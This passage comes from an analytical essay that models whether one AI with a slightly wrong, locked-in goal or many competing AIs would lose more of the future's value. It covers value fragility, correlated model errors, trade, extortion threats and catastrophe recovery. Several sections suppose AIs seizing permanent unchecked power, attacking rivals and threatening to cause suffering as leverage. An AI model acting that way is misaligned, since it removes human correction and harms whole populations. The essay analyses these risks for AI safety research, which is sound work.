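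Scale isn't enough either. If each parcel of resources contributes separately to the total, some use of a parcel must be best, and in the best future, as many parcels as possible are put to that use. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this use is probably far better than almost all others. In wealth, city size and scientific citations, a few cases far exceed the rest, and the value of experiences may follow the same pattern. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about what future minds could feel. But if the conjecture is right, an AI with a slightly different idea of the best use would repeat the wrong use across its whole territory.

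The baseline's 1,000-year horizon weakens the argument from scale. In that time nothing can travel more than 1,000 light years, a small part of the Milky Way's width, so other galaxies are out of reach even in the best feasible future. The argument about the best use of resources still holds.

Some views that put an upper limit on value make a slightly wrong permanent goal less damaging, because extra resources add very little near the limit and wasting them loses very little. This doesn't help if the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, because humanity can then change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, a smooth curve of value against resources is almost straight, so in practice the view is still linear.

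The limit therefore has to apply to the difference that humanity makes, and it must be low enough for humanity to get close to it. How the view combines good and bad things also matters. Suppose it limits the goods and the bads separately, then adds the two results. If a single happy star system gets more than halfway to the upper limit, then on a symmetrical view a single star system of suffering gets more than halfway to the lower one. A civilisation that filled every reachable galaxy would lose over half of the achievable value if the bad things in it added up to one star system's worth.

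If the view subtracts the bads from the goods first and applies the limit to what remains, a wide range of futures does count as mostly great, but some of the resulting judgements are odd. A million galaxies of goods would cancel out a million galaxies of bads, and adding one pleasant star system would lift the future from no better than extinction to mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that an easygoing view is unlikely to be correct.

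They illustrate the disagreement with a future they call common-sense utopia. Civilisation is confined to the solar system, and a hundred billion people are alive at any time, wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like, without war and with very little suffering. In their example, this future scores 0.0001 on a linear view and 0.8 on two bounded views. If a singleton's wrong goal reliably produced such a world, S would be 0.40 on the linear view and 0.88 on the bounded ones. So two people could agree about everything the AI would do and still disagree about whether the multipolar world was better.

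Averaging the three views with equal confidence gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.53, but this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject that assumption, and the methods they find most plausible give the linear view more weight.

### Reasons to expect smaller losses

The opposing case starts from the observation that small changes usually have small effects. *Formalizing the fragility of values* describes a simple case in which possible values are points in a space and the loss grows smoothly with distance from the right point. If the loss is the square of the distance, an error of 0.1 destroys only 0.01 of the future's value, though a hundred independent errors of that size would destroy all of it. Some small changes also have enormous effects. Adding a minus sign to a correct goal changes only one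 character, but it would direct the AI towards the worst outcome instead of the best. The page concludes that, of the approximate goals an AI might really end up with, a sizeable share would lead to catastrophe and a sizeable share to a good future.

An AI's goals may also be limited or mixed. An AI that wants at least one paperclip, rather than as many as possible, is soon satisfied. An AI with many aims might also want people to get some of what they want. If it left humanity 1 per cent of all resources, people could achieve at most 1 per cent of the possible value on a linear view, but on an easygoing view that share might be enough for common-sense utopia. People often hope that human selfishness will be satisfied once everyone is rich enough, and Carlsmith asks whether one could give an AI values that saturate too.

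One reply is that a single insatiable aim would spoil this, because an aim that can always use more resources will tend to get most of them, however modest the AI's other aims are. The AI would also have to want people to live well, not just survive. But a singleton has no rivals, so if its goal really were modest, competition wouldn't force it to seek more resources.

Another argument is that a paperclip maximizer is a poor guide to the AIs people actually build. Developers train these systems to be helpful, harmless and honest, and a slightly distorted idea of helpfulness is much closer to human values than a goal of making paperclips. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* compares such AIs to image classifiers. Someone can doctor a picture so that a classifier makes a mistake no human would, but classifiers can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike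 those they were trained on. AIs with somewhat alien motives might likewise behave well enough in new situations. But the essay calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to stop an AI smarter than humans from seeking power.

The comparison with an image classifier is weakest for a permanent ruler. People don't use a classifier to find the most cat-like of all possible pictures and then fill the world with copies of it, and they can correct it after it fails. An all-powerful AI would face choices far outside its training, and nobody could overrule it. Carlsmith cites the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines that share a track for several stops and then end on opposite sides of the map. Good behaviour in familiar situations is reassuring when people can still stop the AI, but it is much weaker evidence of where a locked-in goal would lead.

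The arguments for small losses are therefore strongest if the AI limits its own optimisation or if an easygoing moral view is correct. If neither is true, a low s seems more likely than a high one, though nobody can reliably estimate s.

### How the verdict changes

With the other inputs at their baseline values, the multipolar world scores 0.47 and the singleton's score is 0.4 + 0.6s.

| Retained value (s) | Singleton's score (S) | Better future |
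|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.22 | Multipolar |
| 0 | 0.40 | Multipolar |
| 0.12 | 0.47 | Equal |
| 0.2 (baseline) | 0.52 | Singleton |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | Singleton |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | Singleton |

The two worlds have equal expected losses when s is 0.12. Someone who thinks that wrong goals retain no value (s = 0) should prefer the multipolar world, with an expected loss of 0.53 against the singleton's 0.60. If s is negative, the average wrong goal produces a future worse than extinction, and the multipolar world's advantage becomes very large. If the AI made only moderate mistakes, the singleton's expected loss would be clearly lower than the multipolar world's.

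The table understates how much depends on fragility because it holds p at 0.4. Goals vary in how much of the benchmark's value they retain, with no natural line between right and wrong ones. A fussier moral view counts some goals as wrong that would otherwise count as right, and also lowers the value of those already counted as wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly argue that people with more easygoing moral views should think a near-best future more likely.

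Suppose a stricter standard halves both inputs, to p = 0.2 and s = 0.1. The singleton's score falls to 0.28, whereas halving s alone would have lowered it only to 0.46, and halving p alone to 0.36. With p at 0.2, the two futures are equal only if wrong goals retain 0.34 of the benchmark's value, almost three times as much as before. With p above 0.47, the singleton would score higher even if wrong goals retained nothing. So someone who believes that value is very fragile can't consistently keep an optimistic estimate of p without a separate reason to think people will get the goals almost exactly right.

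A stricter standard might also lower m, the value of the multipolar world in undisturbed times, because the AIs in that world could have imperfect goals of their own.

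## Whether many AIs with imperfect goals lose less than one

The baseline assumes that the multipolar world achieves m = 0.8 of the benchmark in undisturbed times, and that world came out ahead at s = 0 only because m stayed at 0.8. But if developers can't reliably give one AI the right goal, they will presumably make similar mistakes with a hundred. Anyone who keeps the figure of 0.8 therefore needs to explain how a group of imperfect AIs could produce a better world than a single imperfect AI.

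### A tenth of the AIs or a one-in-ten chance

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine AGIs that each have a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of AGIs survives instead, about a tenth of them will almost certainly be aligned and can advocate for humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people are more likely to survive alongside many AGIs than under one. A critical mass of aligned AGIs might protect people even if most AGIs are not aligned, and people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

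The persistent conflict that they concede could reverse this ranking might be a long war that nobody wins, with people as the civilian casualties.

Their argument is about whether humanity survives and keeps some power. The score measures value instead, and numbers alone don't raise it. Suppose that n AIs each control an equal share of all resources, and that value is linear in resources. An AI with the right goal gets the full value from its share, 1/n, and an AI with a wrong goal gets s/n. If each has a chance p of being right, the expected total is

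n × [p + (1 − p)s]/n = p + (1 − p)s

This equals the singleton's score for any n. If p is 0.1 and s is zero, one AI and a thousand AIs both score 0.1. The result holds even if the AIs' chances aren't independent, because expected values still add.

The number of AIs changes the spread of outcomes but not the expected loss, which stays at 0.9. A single AI achieves either all of the possible value or none of it, which gives a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard deviation falls to 0.07 with twenty independent AIs and 0.03 with a hundred, so the world will almost certainly achieve close to a tenth of the possible value. Someone who dislikes risk may therefore prefer many AIs.

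### When a few allies are enough

Having many AIs raises the expected score if a few aligned ones can secure a good future for everyone. If each of twenty independent AIs has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 88 per cent, and the chance that at least two are is 61 per cent. If two were enough, twenty AIs would be about six times as likely as one to secure a good future.

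The answer depends heavily on how many allies people need. The chance of at least four aligned AIs is 0.13, but the chance of at least five is only 0.04, less than half the chance that a single AI would be aligned. The contrast is sharper among a hundred AIs, where the chance that at least 5 per cent are aligned is 0.98, but the chance that at least 20 per cent are is 0.002. A large population is therefore almost certainly safe if the critical mass is well below a tenth of the AIs, and almost certainly unsafe if it is well above. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't estimate the critical mass.

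The answer presumably depends on how easily the other AIs could destroy the allies. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, an attack succeeds if it takes less time to prepare than the defender's lag in development plus its own preparation time. If an attack takes about 30 days to prepare, the defender is 15 days behind and a defence takes three days, the defence is almost always ready in time. If the defender is 60 days behind and an attack takes six days, the attacker almost always wins. Having more AIs favours defence, because an aspiring ruler has to defeat every rival and each AI has more potential attackers to guard against.

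A small group of allies might well survive and keep humanity alive, but that is much easier than achieving most of the value possible. If they control a tenth of the resources and value is proportional to resources, they can produce only a tenth of the possible value.

Having many AIs helps more if value has diminishing returns. Suppose value rises with the square root of the resources used well, and using all of them well is worth 1. A guaranteed tenth of the resources is then worth about 0.32, while a one-in-ten chance of all of them is worth 0.1. On an easygoing moral view, an ally with a single star system might be enough to make the future close to the best possible.

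Returns to resources could also increase. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this person only a quarter of the possible value, so a 50 per cent chance of getting all of it would be better. A guaranteed tenth of the matter would give only a hundredth of the value. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. Linear views are much more common in this debate, and they also support much of the case that value is fragile, so the people who worry most about a slightly wrong singleton often have the least to gain from there being many AIs.

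### If none of the AIs has the right goal

The thought experiment assumes that some AIs are aligned. If value is fragile, a tenth of the AIs might have roughly human values while none has exactly the right ones. Carlsmith asks whether a world shared among many such agents is any better than a world run by one. He thinks people often feel that the shared world must be better, but he doesn't know of a strong argument for this.

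In the simplest picture, the agents divide up the universe and each optimises its own part. One makes paperclips, another staples and a third thumb-tacks. If all of these are worthless, a universe containing all three is no better than a universe of paperclips. In the formula, p is zero and the score is s.

The agents might instead bargain until they act like one agent with a merged goal, as Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent systems to do. The merged goal would probably still be slightly wrong, so fragility would apply to it too. Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky's expectation is a prediction about how real AIs would behave and needs its own evidence.

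Carlsmith also considers reasons why many AIs might be better than one. With many AIs, one is more likely to have your values. But if value is fragile, that AI would need exactly your values, which remains unlikely even in a large population. Rivals might also limit each other's power, so that each gets perhaps 90 per cent of what it wants instead of 99.9999 per cent, and none optimises to the extreme. Carlsmith can't think of a compelling example of this, and he notes that an agent with rivals still picks the best option available to it. Finally, agents who constantly deal with one another might create something healthier than a set of separate territories, much as an ecosystem is more than its species. He finds this worth exploring but doesn't see why the result would be better by the standards of someone whose values nobody in that world shares.

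The idea of limits looks stronger if the AIs make decisions together. The AI described earlier misjudges 1 per cent of a million states at random and so achieves only 0.45 on average, although the best state is worth 0.9. If three such AIs make their errors independently and choose the state whose lowest rating among the three is highest, a bad state can win only if all three misjudge it and rate it highly. On average, all three misjudge only one state in the million, and the chance that they all rate it above 0.9 is one in a thousand. They would therefore almost certainly choose a state worth about 0.9, twice the single AI's average.

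Having many AIs helps if their goals are right almost everywhere and badly wrong in only a few places. It doesn't help if one AI's goal is to make paperclips and another's is to make staples, because they disagree about nearly every state of the world. It also doesn't help if the AIs divide the territory instead of sharing decisions, or if they all make the same errors.

### What trade can add

AIs with different goals could also do better by trading than by fighting. Tomasik's example has two equally strong groups competing to control the future. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most habitats disappear. Each group values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so a fight is worth 50 to each. But the welfarists could agree to remove only 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the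 ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Each side might then get 60 for certain.

The two sides gain from a deal because they care most about different things. If they wanted exactly opposite things, one side would lose as much from each concession as the other gained, and a deal would be no better than the gamble. Tomasik expects any bargain to reflect each side's chance of winning a fight. So if humanity's advocates had a tenth of the power, they would start with a claim to about a tenth of the value, and trade could add to that.

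Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia*, considers when such deals could preserve most of the value of the future. The gains are largest when groups want different resources. If most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and a minority wants to fill the universe with happy beings, the minority can take all the other galaxies and both groups get nearly everything they want. Groups can also share the same resources if some hybrid good satisfies both. Suppose one group values only bliss and another mainly wisdom, and each controls half the resources. If they act separately, each gets half of what it wants. If a society of blissful and wise people is 80 per cent as good by each group's standards as its own ideal, both do better by pooling their resources to build it.

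Hybrid goods are much harder to find when both groups have linear values and each has a very specific idea of how best to use resources. For example, probably nothing can be both a paperclip and a flourishing life. Similar goals don't necessarily help. Forethought gives the example of two people who both value worship but have different gods, and who each have less to offer the other than a third person who cares mostly about the environment. If value is fragile, an AI with an almost correct idea of happiness might be a worse trading partner than one with a completely alien goal, because it would want the same resources for a slightly different purpose.

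The AIs would also have to reach and keep their agreements. Wars and lawsuits show that people often fail to do so even when a deal would leave both sides better off. Tomasik suggests that the sides may disagree about who would win, that they may have reasons to bluff, and that people become less willing to compromise when someone offers them money for something they hold sacred. Forethought is more hopeful about AI, since superintelligent negotiators could find far more deals and might be able to make unbreakable contracts.

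The same ability to make binding commitments makes threats more dangerous. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Bob loses whether he gives in or refuses. People with the right values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

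Executed threats do the most damage on views that give more weight to bad things than to good ones. Suppose suffering counts ten times as heavily as happiness, and rivals spend 5 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats. If the best use of all resources is worth 1, the other 95 per cent can contribute at most 0.95 and the threats subtract 0.5, leaving at most 0.45. If rivals spent 9 per cent on threats, almost no net value would remain. A singleton would avoid this loss because it has no rivals. Forethought thinks that reliable protection against threats would justify optimism about trade on most bounded views, but that a mostly great future would remain unlikely on linear views.

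Trade also requires at least one party with the right values. Forethought warns that this becomes less likely if only a few people hold power, so a world with three dominant AIs may gain much less from trade than one with thousands. Even with many parties, a majority could ban something that only a minority values, such as a new form of life. Still, the arguments about convergence and compromise led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value, given survival, from less than 1 per cent of what it could be to between 5 and 10 per cent.

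### Conflict and competition

Rivalry may reduce value even if the AIs never go to war. Each has to guard against attacks, and in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model an AI should almost always attack if it has some chance of winning and would lose little by failing. Fragility strengthens this motive, because an AI has much more to gain from defeating its rivals if it regards a future under their goals as worthless. If the AIs used a fifth of their resources for weapons and defences, that alone would lower m from 0.8 to 0.64. The wars themselves belong in c and h, so including them in m would count them twice.

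Competition may also change which goals survive. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* describes a worry from Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*. AIs can copy themselves very quickly, so their numbers may grow until resources are scarce. An AI that spends anything on art or human welfare then has less left for growth, so values that don't help it spread may disappear.

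Slightly slower growth could matter a lot over 1,000 years. Suppose AIs with the right goal start with 40 per cent of all resources and grow by 1.8 per cent a year because they spend some of their resources on people, while the others grow by 2 per cent. After 1,000 years, the first group's share will have fallen to about 9 per cent. Its share averages 21 per cent over the period, so m would be only 0.21 if value were linear and the wrong goals were worthless.

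This outcome isn't inevitable. If AIs can preserve their goals and defend their property, they may be able to stop competing for growth. Competition might favour altruists, since people who care about the distant future tend to save and invest more than people who want to consume now. But Forethought points out that a patient investor can just as easily have a selfish or misguided goal, and that the most important decisions may come too soon for slow growth to matter.

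### When AIs make the same mistakes

The 0.61 chance of having at least two allies depends on the twenty AIs being independent. AIs that learn from similar data by similar methods may all go wrong together. In the extreme case, either all twenty are aligned or none is, and the chance of having at least two allies falls to 0.1, the same as the chance that a single AI is aligned. If this extreme case and full independence are equally likely, the chance of having at least two allies is 0.35.

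Current language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, which suggests that progress alone won't make AIs' mistakes more independent.

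Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions whose answers later became known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper suggests that the causes are overlapping training data and similarities in architecture and in training from human feedback. Some of the answers may have leaked into the training data, so the exact figures are uncertain.

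Correlation limits how much extra AIs can add. The Kish effective sample size converts n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. If the average correlation is ρ, it equals

n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies this idea to panels of AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. Ten judges with an average correlation of 0.206 were equivalent to only 3.5 independent judges, and a panel of sixteen was equivalent to 4.7. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was equivalent to about 2.2 and did not meaningfully outperform its best single member. If the goals of twenty AIs had a correlation of 0.2, outcomes would vary as much as they would with about four independent AIs. Adding more AIs at the same correlation would never raise that number above five.

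*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that the amount of excess agreement among models depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. If a question is hard, many models will get it wrong without sharing any particular flaw. This matters for explaining why models agree. But if some moral questions are so hard that every AI gets them wrong, having many AIs won't help, even if their errors don't come from a shared flaw.

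Wrong answers also differ from wrong goals. The closest evidence on goals comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), which infers the preferences of language models and finds that they become more alike as the models get larger. The paper suggests that shared training data is the main reason. Stated preferences in today's models may not predict the goals of a far more powerful AI. But if the trend continued, the AIs in a multipolar world might have nearly the same mistaken goals. They could then have less reason to fight, but they would fail to check one another on the mistakes they shared.

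### How m changes the verdict

The singleton scores 0.40 if p is 0.4 and wrong goals retain no value. The multipolar world scores m times 0.59, which accounts for the baseline's losses from recoverable and terminal catastrophes. The table shows which world scores higher at different values of m when s is zero. The figure for trade is invented.

| Assumption about the multipolar world | m | M | Better future |
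|---|---|---|---|
| Linear value, divided resources, no trade | 0.40 | 0.24 | Singleton |
| Value rises with the square root of resources | 0.63 | 0.37 | Singleton |
| Trade adds 0.3 to the linear case | 0.70 | 0.41 | Multipolar |
| Baseline value, unaffected by fragility | 0.80 | 0.47 | Multipolar |

Someone who sets s to zero because value is fragile, but leaves m at 0.8, assumes that fragility ruins the singleton's future but not the multipolar one. If every AI in the multipolar world has the same 40 per cent chance of a right goal, m falls to 0.4 and the singleton leads by 0.16. To break even, m must be 0.68, so trade, useful allies or something else would have to add 0.28 to the linear result of 0.4.

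A more generous s doesn't remove the problem. With s back at 0.2, the linear result gives m = 0.52, the same as the singleton's score, but M is only 0.31. Whenever m equals the singleton's score and that score is positive, catastrophes make the multipolar world worse than the singleton. Fragility therefore favours the multipolar world only if that world is largely unaffected by it.

Perhaps the best reason to think a multipolar world could do better is that nobody has locked in its goals. People or AIs who notice a mistake can still correct it, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of repeated revision, provided they keep enough power to insist on the change. But the corrections have to come fairly quickly. If they raised the multipolar world's value steadily from 0.4 to a perfect 1 over the 1,000 years, M would be 0.40, no better than the singleton's value, because terminal catastrophes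 would often strike before the best centuries.

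## How to count recurring catastrophes

In the baseline, a recoverable catastrophe strikes the multipolar world every two centuries and destroys fifty years' worth of value, so c is 0.25. Two people who agree on how often such disasters happen and how long they last could still disagree about c. One might think the fifty years of value are lost for good, and the other that they will only arrive fifty years late. Someone else might doubt that civilisation always recovers fully. The choice between these ways of counting can alone change which future scores higher.

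### Loss, delay and hidden permanence

Counting a disaster as a loss makes sense if the future has a fixed end. In the baseline, the future ends after a thousand years whatever happens, so each ruined year leaves one fewer good year. Nature can also impose a fixed end, because stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the light, and later generations can't recover that energy.

A disaster delays value without destroying it if it also postpones the end of civilisation by the same amount. Suppose civilisation has ten good centuries ahead and will end when it uses up a resource that doesn't decay, such as a stock of minerals. A war that ruins fifty years then pushes everything after it back by fifty years, and the ten good centuries still happen. If we count disasters this way, c is zero and M, the multipolar world's score, rises from 0.47 to 0.63, well above the singleton's 0.52.

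That figure is a little too generous, because a world that takes longer to complete its ten good centuries also faces terminal hazard for longer. If disasters waste a quarter of all time, ten good centuries take 13.3 centuries to complete. At a hazard of 0.05 per century, the average chance of surviving to enjoy them falls from 0.79 to 0.73, and M is 0.58, so the multipolar world still leads.

Both calculations assume that recovery always succeeds. But perhaps one disaster in ten looks like the others at first and turns out to be permanent. The survivors might rebuild their cities under a regime that nobody can ever remove. Since disasters strike at a rate of 0.5 per century, this would double the terminal hazard from 0.05 to 0.1 per century. Even with c at zero, M falls to 0.51, and the singleton is narrowly ahead again. The two futures are equal if about 9 per cent of disasters are permanent,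 or about 4 per cent if delays also lengthen the exposure to hazard. Anyone who counts disasters as mere delays therefore has to be very confident about recovery.

### Whether later lives make up for lost ones

*High risk, low reward* opens with two cases from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the first, a war kills 99 per cent of humanity and recovery takes centuries, while in the second, the same war kills everyone. Parfit thought the second war many times worse, partly because it prevents all the lives that would have followed. Someone who counts disasters as delays would go further and say that the first war does almost no harm in the long run if the survivors' descendants eventually live all the lives it postponed.

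One objection to a c of zero is that the billions who died get nothing from the recovery. On a total view of ethics, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, a good life counts the same whoever lives it, so a life next century can replace one lost in this century. But this supports a c of zero only if the replacement happens. If the thousand years end on schedule, the lost lives are still missing from the total.

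On a person-affecting view, what matters is how things go for particular people, so one person's life can't make up for the loss of another's. Bostrom considers a version that counts only people who exist now or will exist anyway. If none of them lives long enough to benefit from settling space, he reckons that sudden extinction would deprive the six billion people alive when he wrote of an average of forty years each. He calls this a large disaster, but roughly the same size as world poverty, hunger and disease. On such a view, a war that killed 99 per cent of people would be almost as bad as extinction, so whether a catastrophe is recoverable or terminal matters much less.

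A strict person-affecting view also makes the comparison hard to interpret, since both futures consist mostly of people who don't exist yet. A more moderate view counts future people fully but holds that no later birth cancels an early death. On that view, c stays above zero even if civilisation recovers completely. The break-even value of c is about 0.17, or 35 years' worth of value per disaster. Anyone who thinks the deaths in each disaster are worse than losing that much value should prefer the singleton, if the rest of the baseline is right. But the same rule must apply to a singleton that kills people on its way to power, and the baseline doesn't count those deaths.

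### A percentage point against ten million years

The best-known argument for treating delays as minor comes from Bostrom, who made it in 2003 while discussing the energy wasted because nobody has settled space. He assumes that the local supercluster has ten trillion stars and that each could support ten billion people. Every second of delay in settling it then means losing more than ten trillion potential lives, which seems to make speed the top priority. Philosophers call this loss astronomical waste.

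Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now could speed up or delay their settlement by perhaps a few decades. If the future would last a billion years, raising the chance of losing all of it by one percentage point is as bad in expectation as a delay of ten million years (1 per cent of the total). The longer the future would last, the longer the equivalent delay.

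The argument assumes that lives that never begin count as losses and that value adds up, at least roughly, across people and across time. Bostrom points out that one needn't be a utilitarian to accept this, since friendship, beauty or knowledge could add up in the same way. But many people reject these premises, and they may reach a different result. On a person-affecting view, for example, speed would matter as well as safety, because the people alive today might benefit enormously from settling space if they live to see it.

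The future must also be very long. With the baseline's horizon of 1,000 years, one percentage point of extinction risk today is only as bad as a ten-year delay, so a single fifty-year setback is as bad as five percentage points of extinction risk.

Even on the longest horizon, Bostrom's argument is about a single delay. A fifty-year setback is one twenty-millionth of a billion-year future. But if the same setback happens every two centuries for as long as civilisation lasts, and the lost years are never made up, it removes a quarter of the value however long the future is. So the argument justifies setting c to zero only if the disasters eventually stop or the lost value later arrives in full.

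### How well civilisations recover

Human populations have recovered from many disasters, though these were smaller than a global collapse. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) used radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites to trace prehistoric populations in 16 regions, assuming that more people leave more datable remains. They found 154 downturns over 30,000 years, periods when a population was well below the level expected from its usual growth. The median downturn lasted 98 years, and only about a third of the downturns cut activity by more than half.

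Full recovery was less common. In 86 per cent of cases the population was still below its starting level when the downturn ended, although about 40 per cent of downturns ended with the population at 90 per cent or more of that level. New downturns often interrupted the recovery. Populations that went through downturns more often withstood them better and recovered faster, which suggests that societies can learn from downturns. If c fell steadily from 0.25 to zero over the thousand years as people learned, M would be 0.54 and the multipolar world would rank higher. But these were regional declines, and people from elsewhere could move into an emptied region, which would be impossible if the whole planet were emptied.

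A global collapse might take much longer to undo. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez examined a pessimistic case in which survivors lose both industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering. She expects farming to return fairly easily, because people in several places invented it independently once the climate became stable after the last ice age. The return of industry is harder to predict because industry has arisen only once. Some historians think that the Roman Empire or Song-dynasty China could have industrialised, while others think that Britain needed an unusual mix of cheap energy, high wages and a culture of invention. Rodriguez's best guess is that the right conditions would occur once every 10,000 years if history ran again.

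Survivors would also have books, engines and scrap metal that the first farmers lacked, though fewer easily reached fossil fuels. Rodriguez guesses that they would industrialise 3 to 90 times faster than people did the first time. This would take 100 to 3,700 years in her best case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in her pessimistic case. She then estimates the risk that a natural disaster would kill everyone before they recovered, using an annual rate of 1 in 870,000 derived from how long the genus *Homo* has survived. This gives a 97 to 99.99 per cent chance of recovery.

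If that were the whole risk, at most 3 per cent of collapses would be permanent, which is below both break-even shares. But the estimate covers only natural extinction, leaving out wars between the survivors and the chance that progress stops for good. Rodriguez published it as an old, incomplete draft and warned that parts were probably wrong. She now thinks stagnation is more likely than she did then, mainly because extreme global warming might make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

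Her ranges also show that whether a disaster is recoverable depends on the timescale. A collapse that takes 1,000 years to reverse is a brief interruption over a million years, but if it happens at the start of the baseline's thousand years, it destroys everything that counts. The baseline's catastrophes take away only fifty years each, half of Rodriguez's shortest estimate, so they have to be events like world wars or severe plagues that leave industry standing. *How long until recovery after collapse* adds that recovery time depends on how complex the society was, how much it lost and what level counts as recovered, and that all such estimates are very rough.

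Simulations also give a wide range of results. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models several futures over 1,000 years, with 200 runs of each. In two scenarios with abundant resources, civilisation never collapses. It collapses about 4.5 times in the Sword of Damocles scenario, close to the baseline's five disasters, and nearly ten times in Big Brother. In Deus Ex Machina, collapse comes late, around the year 689 on average, and civilisation is active about 91 per cent of the time. If the other 9 per cent were the only loss from recoverable catastrophes, M would be 0.57. The differences come from each scenario's assumptions about the world, so we can't use the simulations to decide which rate to expect.

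### Recovery that leaves a weaker world

A civilisation that regains its old technology also regains the ability to destroy itself. *Update on civilizational collapse research* (Ladish, 2020) treats the level of existential risk in a recovered civilisation as uncertain. People who remember a collapse might be more careful with weapons, or they might rebuild in a poorer and more violent world.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how survivable disruptions could add up to a permanent catastrophe. Cyberattacks, mass surveillance, widespread false information and job losses from automation could each do limited damage while slowly weakening markets, democratic institutions and public trust. Eventually a modest shock would set off failures that spread from one weakened system to the next, and society could not recover. Someone who assessed each disruption separately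 would classify every one before the last as recoverable.

In the formula, this means the terminal hazard, h, rises over time. Suppose each recoverable catastrophe adds 0.02 per century to h. If one occurs every two centuries, h triples from 0.05 to 0.15 over the thousand years, and M is 0.55 when c is zero. A constant h of 0.10 would give the same 37 per cent chance of surviving to the end, but M would be only 0.51. M is higher when the hazard builds up slowly because more of the good centuries happen before the terminal catastrophe.

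Kasirzadeh describes a possible mechanism, while the study by Riris and colleagues is evidence for the opposite tendency, that repeated trouble makes societies tougher. But the prehistoric populations in that study were small and mostly separate, so a failure in one did little harm to the rest. A world economy that relies on shared AI systems could fail in many places at once. It's therefore doubtful that the archaeological pattern would hold there, at least for disasters that spread through those systems.

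### What the incidents of 2026 can show

The AI security incidents of 2026 involve real AI systems, but they are better evidence about particular failures than about the hazard rate. They can show whether a given safeguard held and, if it didn't, how quickly people noticed. With reliable figures for the number of systems in use and for unreported cases, one could also estimate how often small incidents happen.

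They can't provide a value for h. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the path to an existential catastrophe into steps. A dangerous process has to begin, affect the real world, spread widely, defeat attempts to stop it, cause a civilisation-scale catastrophe and then prevent recovery. Each step needs its own evidence, and showing that the first one happens gives little reason to expect the last.

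As a hypothetical example, ten incidents a year would make a thousand in a century. They would add 0.01 to h if one in 100,000 turned into a terminal catastrophe, and 0.1 if one in 10,000 did. The break-even value of h, 0.029, lies between the two, and counting contained incidents cannot show which fraction is right, however many there are.

The absence of anything worse in 2026 is hardly reassuring either. A given year has a 99.95 per cent chance of passing without a terminal catastrophe if h is 0.05 per century, and still a 99.5 per cent chance if h is ten times higher.

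### How a constant hazard accumulates

Under the baseline's hazard, the multipolar world has a 39 per cent chance of ending within ten centuries. A constant risk of 1 per cent per century would lower that to about 10 per cent, and a risk of 20 per cent would raise it to 89 per cent. Over much longer periods, even a low constant risk makes survival very unlikely. *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates that, at Stern's figure of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years.

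Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, uses this kind of calculation against Bostrom's later claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Bostrom assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, a scenario he calls conservative. That makes 10 million billion lives in all. Humanity would have even one chance in 100 million of lasting that long only if the risk per century were below about two in a million. At a constant 20 per cent per century, the expected number of future lives is only about four billion.

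A constant hazard also undermines Bostrom's estimate of how long a delay is worth accepting to reduce risk. *High risk, low reward* gives a formula for the value of lowering this century's risk when later centuries stay as dangerous as before. If the constant risk is r percentage points per century, cutting this century's risk by f points is worth f/r centuries of ordinary life. At a constant risk of 20 per cent, a one-point cut is worth five years, compared with Bostrom's ten million. At 1 per cent, the same cut removes this century's risk entirely and is worth a century.

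### Whether the danger passes

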